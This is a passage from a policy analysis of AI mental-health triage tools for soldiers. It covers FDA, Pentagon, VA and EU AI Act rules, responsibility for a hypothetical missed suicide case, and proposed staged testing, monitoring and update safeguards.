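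The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), exempt software has to meet four conditions:

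1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms or records.
3. It supports a health care professional's decision without replacing it.
4. It lets that professional check the basis for each recommendation independently.

Software that fails any of these is a device. The FDA defines professionals as people licensed, registered or certified to provide health care. Molhim advises soldiers directly, so it would be a device in the United States. Train the Trainers probably would be too, because its users are unlicensed peer trainers. Yarlagadda and colleagues call its assessments "non-clinical", but software that rates distress and advises on evacuation is hard to classify as non-medical.

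A certified medic might count as a professional, but urgency is a second obstacle. The FDA assumes that someone making a time-critical decision cannot properly check the software's reasoning. In one of its examples, software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can escape enforcement, but not if it predicts an event within 24 hours. By analogy, a tool that helps a psychologist choose between group and individual therapy might be exempt, while one that warns of a suicide risk that same night would be a device. Tools that analyse voices or continuous wearable data fail the first condition.

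If a tool counts as a medical device, the FDA can demand evidence before a company sells it, although the agency leaves some low-risk software alone. The agency's guidance, unlike the statute, is not binding. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the January revision keeps many earlier policies and is not a fundamental move towards deregulation. It is less clear how device law applies to software that an army builds for itself and never sells.

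By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of which used generative AI for mental health, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). At that meeting, outside experts considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to adults with depression who are not in therapy. They wanted trials to count the safety events the chatbot missed, and evaluation to begin under a clinician's oversight. They were far more worried about a version that diagnosed people on its own, because they thought current AI could not reliably detect suicidality or rule out other illnesses.

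The advice of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee does not bind the agency, and the committee's questions concerned civilian patients. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that a provider should examine each patient before prescribing the device, including for drug use and metabolic illness, and agree a plan in case symptoms get worse. This safeguard would be difficult to apply at the front, where a unit might want a triage tool precisely because it has no provider.

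### What Congress and the Pentagon require

Congress has done more to encourage the military to use AI in mental health care than to regulate that use. According to a House committee's summary, the 2026 defence bill called on the Pentagon to prioritise AI for mental health, but Nextgov/FCW found no such mandate in the bill's 3,086 pages. The closest language is in the committee's report, which "strongly encourages" the Air Force to prioritise research on AI tools that identify people at risk.

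In the same report, the committee directed the Pentagon to brief it on suicide prevention by 1 February 2026, including on whether the Pentagon's programmes work. Committee reports are not law, though departments usually take them seriously. None of these passages, as Nextgov/FCW describes them, sets an error limit or requires a trial. ClearanceJobs reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs received similar encouragement.

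In 2020 the Pentagon adopted general principles for AI that keep its personnel responsible for the systems they use, but it does not appear to have published rules for AI in psychological triage. Under a more specific 2025 White House memorandum, federal agencies must identify "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as health and safety. They must test such systems before deployment, monitor them, train their users and provide human oversight. The memorandum's examples include patient risk assessment, but it exempts national security systems, which might include a tool on a battlefield network.

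### The veterans' department and its chatbots

Tools can reach clinical use without these safeguards, as happened at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). In a January 2026 memorandum, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the VA Office of Inspector General warned that two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, posed a potential risk to patients. Staff were using them for clinical work, and the department had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks. Task & Purpose notes that the memorandum named no case in which the chatbots had endangered a patient.

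The VA Office of Inspector General's final report in June, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), confirmed the concern. Of 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another, 79 were clinical, mostly for drafting notes or summarising care. The department classified a separate tool that drafts notes from appointments as high-impact and applied all the safeguards to it. It did not classify the chatbots this way, although staff used them for similar work. The department's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines, and one said the policy was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level".

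The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chatbot writes new text, which can contain errors. They cite a study in which AI-written clinical notes left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant information, and 17% of those omissions were serious. At that rate, triage summaries of ten conversations with 100 relevant sentences each would have about six serious omissions, one of which could be a soldier's only remark about suicide.

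The inspectors also searched the department's incident reports, about 180,000 a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety because the reporting system had no category for AI and the department could not identify records that a chatbot had helped write. The Defense Health Agency shares this system, so errors by a military triage tool could go undetected for the same reasons. The department now plans to add an AI category and aims to carry out the inspectors' three recommendations, on permitted uses, safeguards and incident monitoring, by April 2027.

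An army could avoid the high-impact label by calling its triage tool advisory. The inspectors used Copilot Chat in their own review and said this use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. That is reasonable for staff who can check every output against a document. A peer trainer with no clinician to call has much less to check the software's advice against, so it could become the principal basis for his decision even if the manual calls the tool advisory.

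### Soldiers and civilians under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act bans employers from using AI to infer emotions from biometric data such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this exception is narrow and does not cover general monitoring of workers for stress. A civilian employer therefore could not scan its drivers' voices for signs of depression, but an army could scan its soldiers' voices without breaching the Act, although other laws, such as those on privacy, might still prohibit it.

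If a civilian hospital in Hamburg buys the same tool for its emergency department, the Act applies because the tool now has a civilian purpose. The Act lists emergency patient triage as high-risk, so duties on risk management, logging and human oversight will apply once those provisions take effect. A soldier triaged there would then have the same protection as a civilian patient, and more than he would have at his base.

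The case is harder if the army pays the hospital to screen only soldiers, to decide who is fit to deploy. The military exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on who runs it, so the hospital could argue that the Act does not apply. The result might depend on whether doctors also use the soldiers' answers for treatment. A contract could avoid the uncertainty by requiring the civilian standard for every patient.

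### Who is responsible for a missed suicide risk?

Suppose Corporal Lind, a peer trainer who has been awake for 30 hours, types that a gunner is sleeping badly and feels like a burden. The software rates the gunner "mild" and suggests rest. Lind does not ask about suicide. The gunner goes back on guard alone and shoots himself before dawn.

The developer could have made the software require an answer about suicide before giving any rating. If the developer never tested cases in which a suicidal soldier states no plan, it supplied a tool with a danger it had not tested for. The medical command chose the tool, accepted the evidence for it and decided that a short course was enough training to supervise it. Only the command could have required a clinician to review the case or kept the tool out of the unit.

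If Lind's training had taught him to ask, he made a mistake in not asking. But he could not know how often the software misses suicidal soldiers, and he was exhausted. The commander set the duty roster that kept Lind awake and put the gunner on guard alone. The commander's blame for leaving the gunner alone depends on what anyone had told him, but he did not need medical information to see that Lind needed sleep.

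An investigator who begins with the last human decision will reach Lind first. Yarlagadda and colleagues write that the peer trainer in the Train the Trainers design "retains full authority over all actions", so the log would record that Lind was free to ignore the advice and followed it. Calling the tool advisory therefore tends to shift blame to the person with the least training. The label's proper use is to let Lind call for help without the software's permission, but it gives him no way to find errors that the developer and the medical command missed.

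The FDA's advisers also left the question of responsibility open. One committee member complained that responsibility among developers, clinicians and patients remained poorly defined. Nicholas Jacobson, who developed the therapy chatbot Therabot, told the FDA meeting that developers should bear most of the responsibility when a tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said that the organisations deploying a tool usually carry the liability. An app developer argued that the human in the loop should be a licensed clinician, and that regulators must require enough clinicians for the number of users.

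Lawsuits are unlikely to correct this in the US military. Under the Feres doctrine, from a 1950 Supreme Court decision, service members generally cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service. A 2019 law allows malpractice claims over care at military hospitals and clinics, but a peer trainer at an outpost is not a provider at one. The gunner's family might have no one to sue, though Lind could still face discipline.

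In *A conceptual multi-agent architecture for mental health triage in post-conflict Arabic-speaking populations*, Shahin and Masry (2026) propose a design for Syria in which a licensed clinician reviews every case the software rates severe or a crisis, and every case it leaves unrated, before anyone acts. That clinician bears clinical responsibility and liability. Community health workers review moderate cases and a daily summary of mild ones.

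This protects the junior worker better, but it might not have saved the gunner, because his "mild" rating would have gone into the daily summary. It also needs clinicians, and north-west Syria has two practising psychiatrists for nearly four million people. Shahin and Masry have not built or tested the system.

A fairer arrangement would make each party responsible for the errors it can prevent. Before deployment, a senior medical officer would sign to take responsibility for the tool's known error rates, the training and the clinical cover, and the developer would sign for its tests and warnings. The commander would be responsible for providing rest and time to supervise. A peer trainer would be responsible only for what the army had trained him to do, such as staying with the soldier, asking about suicide and calling for help.

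### Four stages of testing

The advisory committee's preference for stepwise evaluation suits a triage tool, because early failures then harm nobody. The stages and limits below are a proposal:

| Stage | Who sees the tool's output | Condition for moving on | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | Researchers | Every stated suicide plan caught, and at most 3 of 150 separate emergencies missed | One missed plan: repair the tool and retest it on new cases |
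| Silent running beside normal care | A clinician outside the unit | No more missed emergencies than in normal care, and no more alerts than the clinic can answer | Three misses in the first 20 emergencies: end the trial |
| Supervised use in one unit | Peer trainers and medics, with a clinician reviewing every case within a day | Calls answered on time, and no pattern of missed cases in random interviews | Any missed emergency: pause and investigate |
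| Wider use | Peer trainers and medics, with random audits | Audits stay satisfactory in each unit | A serious error that could recur: suspend that version everywhere |

The recorded cases should include real soldiers' speech, with its slang and understatement. Similarly, Shahin and Masry put collecting clinical conversations in Syrian Arabic first, because no such collection exists and they cannot test the conversational parts of their design without one.

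Silent running means the tool rates real screenings while the staff decide without seeing its ratings. The outside clinician still has to intervene if the tool flags a suicide plan that everyone else has missed, even though this spoils the comparison for that soldier.

If a trial ended permanently at the first missed emergency, almost no tool would pass. Even a tool that misses only 2% of emergencies has a 95% chance of missing at least one in 150. The rule of ending the trial after three misses in 20 emergencies would wrongly reject such a tool less than 1% of the time, and would reject a tool that misses 20% about four times in five. Once soldiers depend on the tool, every miss justifies a pause, regardless of the statistics.

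### Thirty thousand screenings

If one screening in 200 is an emergency, observing 150 emergencies takes about 30,000 screenings, or seven and a half rounds of screening for the hypothetical brigade of 4,000. Even then, a tool that caught all 150 could have a true miss rate of up to 2%, and one that missed three could have a rate of nearly 6%.

A single unit provides far less evidence. A battalion of 800 would have about four emergencies in one round of screening, and a tool that misses half of all emergencies would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The third stage can test whether medics use the tool properly and whether clinicians answer their calls, but not whether the tool is safe.

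Someone also has to find the emergencies that the tool missed. Interviewing all 30,000 people for ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or more than five years of the assessment time available to the brigade's two licensed officers. Interviewing a random sample of the cleared soldiers would take less time but give a less precise estimate of how many emergencies the tool missed.

Running the tool silently in a clinic could help. If one new patient in ten is an emergency, a test needs only 1,500 patients to include 150 emergencies, and clinicians assess those patients anyway. But people who come to a clinic have often already admitted that something is wrong, so the tool could do well with them and still miss a soldier who hides his symptoms on a routine form.

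Testing with simulated patients can also help, but only partly. Researchers from MIT urged the FDA to require developers to give outsiders access to their systems for testing, and one described using simulated personas to look for failures in unusual cases. An army could run 150 simulated emergencies in a day, including some too dangerous to wait for in real life. These tests can show that a tool fails when a soldier jokes about his plan, but not how often real soldiers joke. If the 150 emergencies are rewordings of ten stories, they provide an amount of evidence closer to ten cases than 150.

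Armies could also pool their data, since eight brigades would reach 30,000 screenings in a single round, but the average could hide a failure in one brigade. Suppose one brigade has 15 emergencies and the tool misses ten of them, perhaps because its soldiers speak a different dialect, while it catches all 135 in the other seven. The pooled miss rate is under 7%, but the rate in that brigade is 67%. Armies should therefore report each unit's results separately, and every unit must use the same version of the tool and the same definition of an emergency. Even a successful test would not show that soldiers recover better, because that would take a randomised trial.

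### Updates that learn from mistakes

Train the Trainers keeps the models fixed during operations, which is wise because nobody can test a tool that changes during the test. Retraining them afterwards on peer trainers' feedback is riskier, because a peer trainer's decision does not prove what was wrong with the soldier.

In the earlier example of 100 emergencies, a supervisor who could overrule the software in both directions doubled the misses from 10 to about 20. If those decisions became training labels, a new model that learned them perfectly would miss 20%. If the miss rate before an update is x, and supervisors keep making mistakes at the rates from the experiment with nurses and physicians, the rate after it is:

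new miss rate = 0.5x + 0.165(1 − x)

With repeated updates, the rate rises to 23%, then 24%, and settles at about 25%. Each new model would still match its training data perfectly, so the developer could report excellent accuracy every time. Real models do not learn labels perfectly, and real supervisors may do better than those in the experiment, but the direction of the error is plausible.

If supervisors could raise the urgency rating but not lower it, the same calculation would halve the number of missed cases with each update. In practice, misses would stop falling once only the cases that supervisors never recognise remained, and unnecessary alarms would accumulate in the training labels. A safer training set would include only cases in which a clinician had assessed the soldier without seeing the software's rating. Jacobson said that his team never used the conversations from Therabot's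 trial to train the model.

Updates are sometimes necessary to correct faults such as REACH VET's weakness in identifying women at risk. ClearanceJobs reports that the revised version also dropped race and ethnicity as variables and added intimate partner violence. For commercial products, the FDA has the predetermined change control plan, a framework for managing future updates to an algorithm. A military plan could specify which changes are permitted, which tests each new version must pass and who can restore the old one. The test cases should stay out of the training data.

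### What to log, report and retest

For each case, the log should record the version of the model and its thresholds, the questions and answers, the rating, who saw it and when, and what they did. It should distinguish an answer of "no" from a question that was not asked. In Lind's case, the log would show within minutes whether the software had failed to flag a warning sign or never received one. The log needs the same access limits as other confidential screening data.

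Staff should report near misses as well as deaths. If the software rates a suicidal soldier "mild" and a medic notices and stays with him, nobody is hurt, but the same version may be making the same error at 40 other posts. Reports should go to a patient safety office outside the unit's chain of command, under a category for AI, and that office should be able to suspend the version everywhere. Staff should report needless evacuations and unanswered calls in the same system, since these are also triage failures.

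Smaller changes can matter as much as a new model, so an army should retest the tool on the recorded cases after any change to the model, the prompt, the threshold, the transcription software or the compression that lets a model run on a laptop. It should also return to silent running before using the tool with a new language or population. Suppliers can also change a product after its evaluation. Copilot Chat could not search the web when the VA Office of Inspector General reviewed it, but by the time the final report appeared, the department had said that it could.
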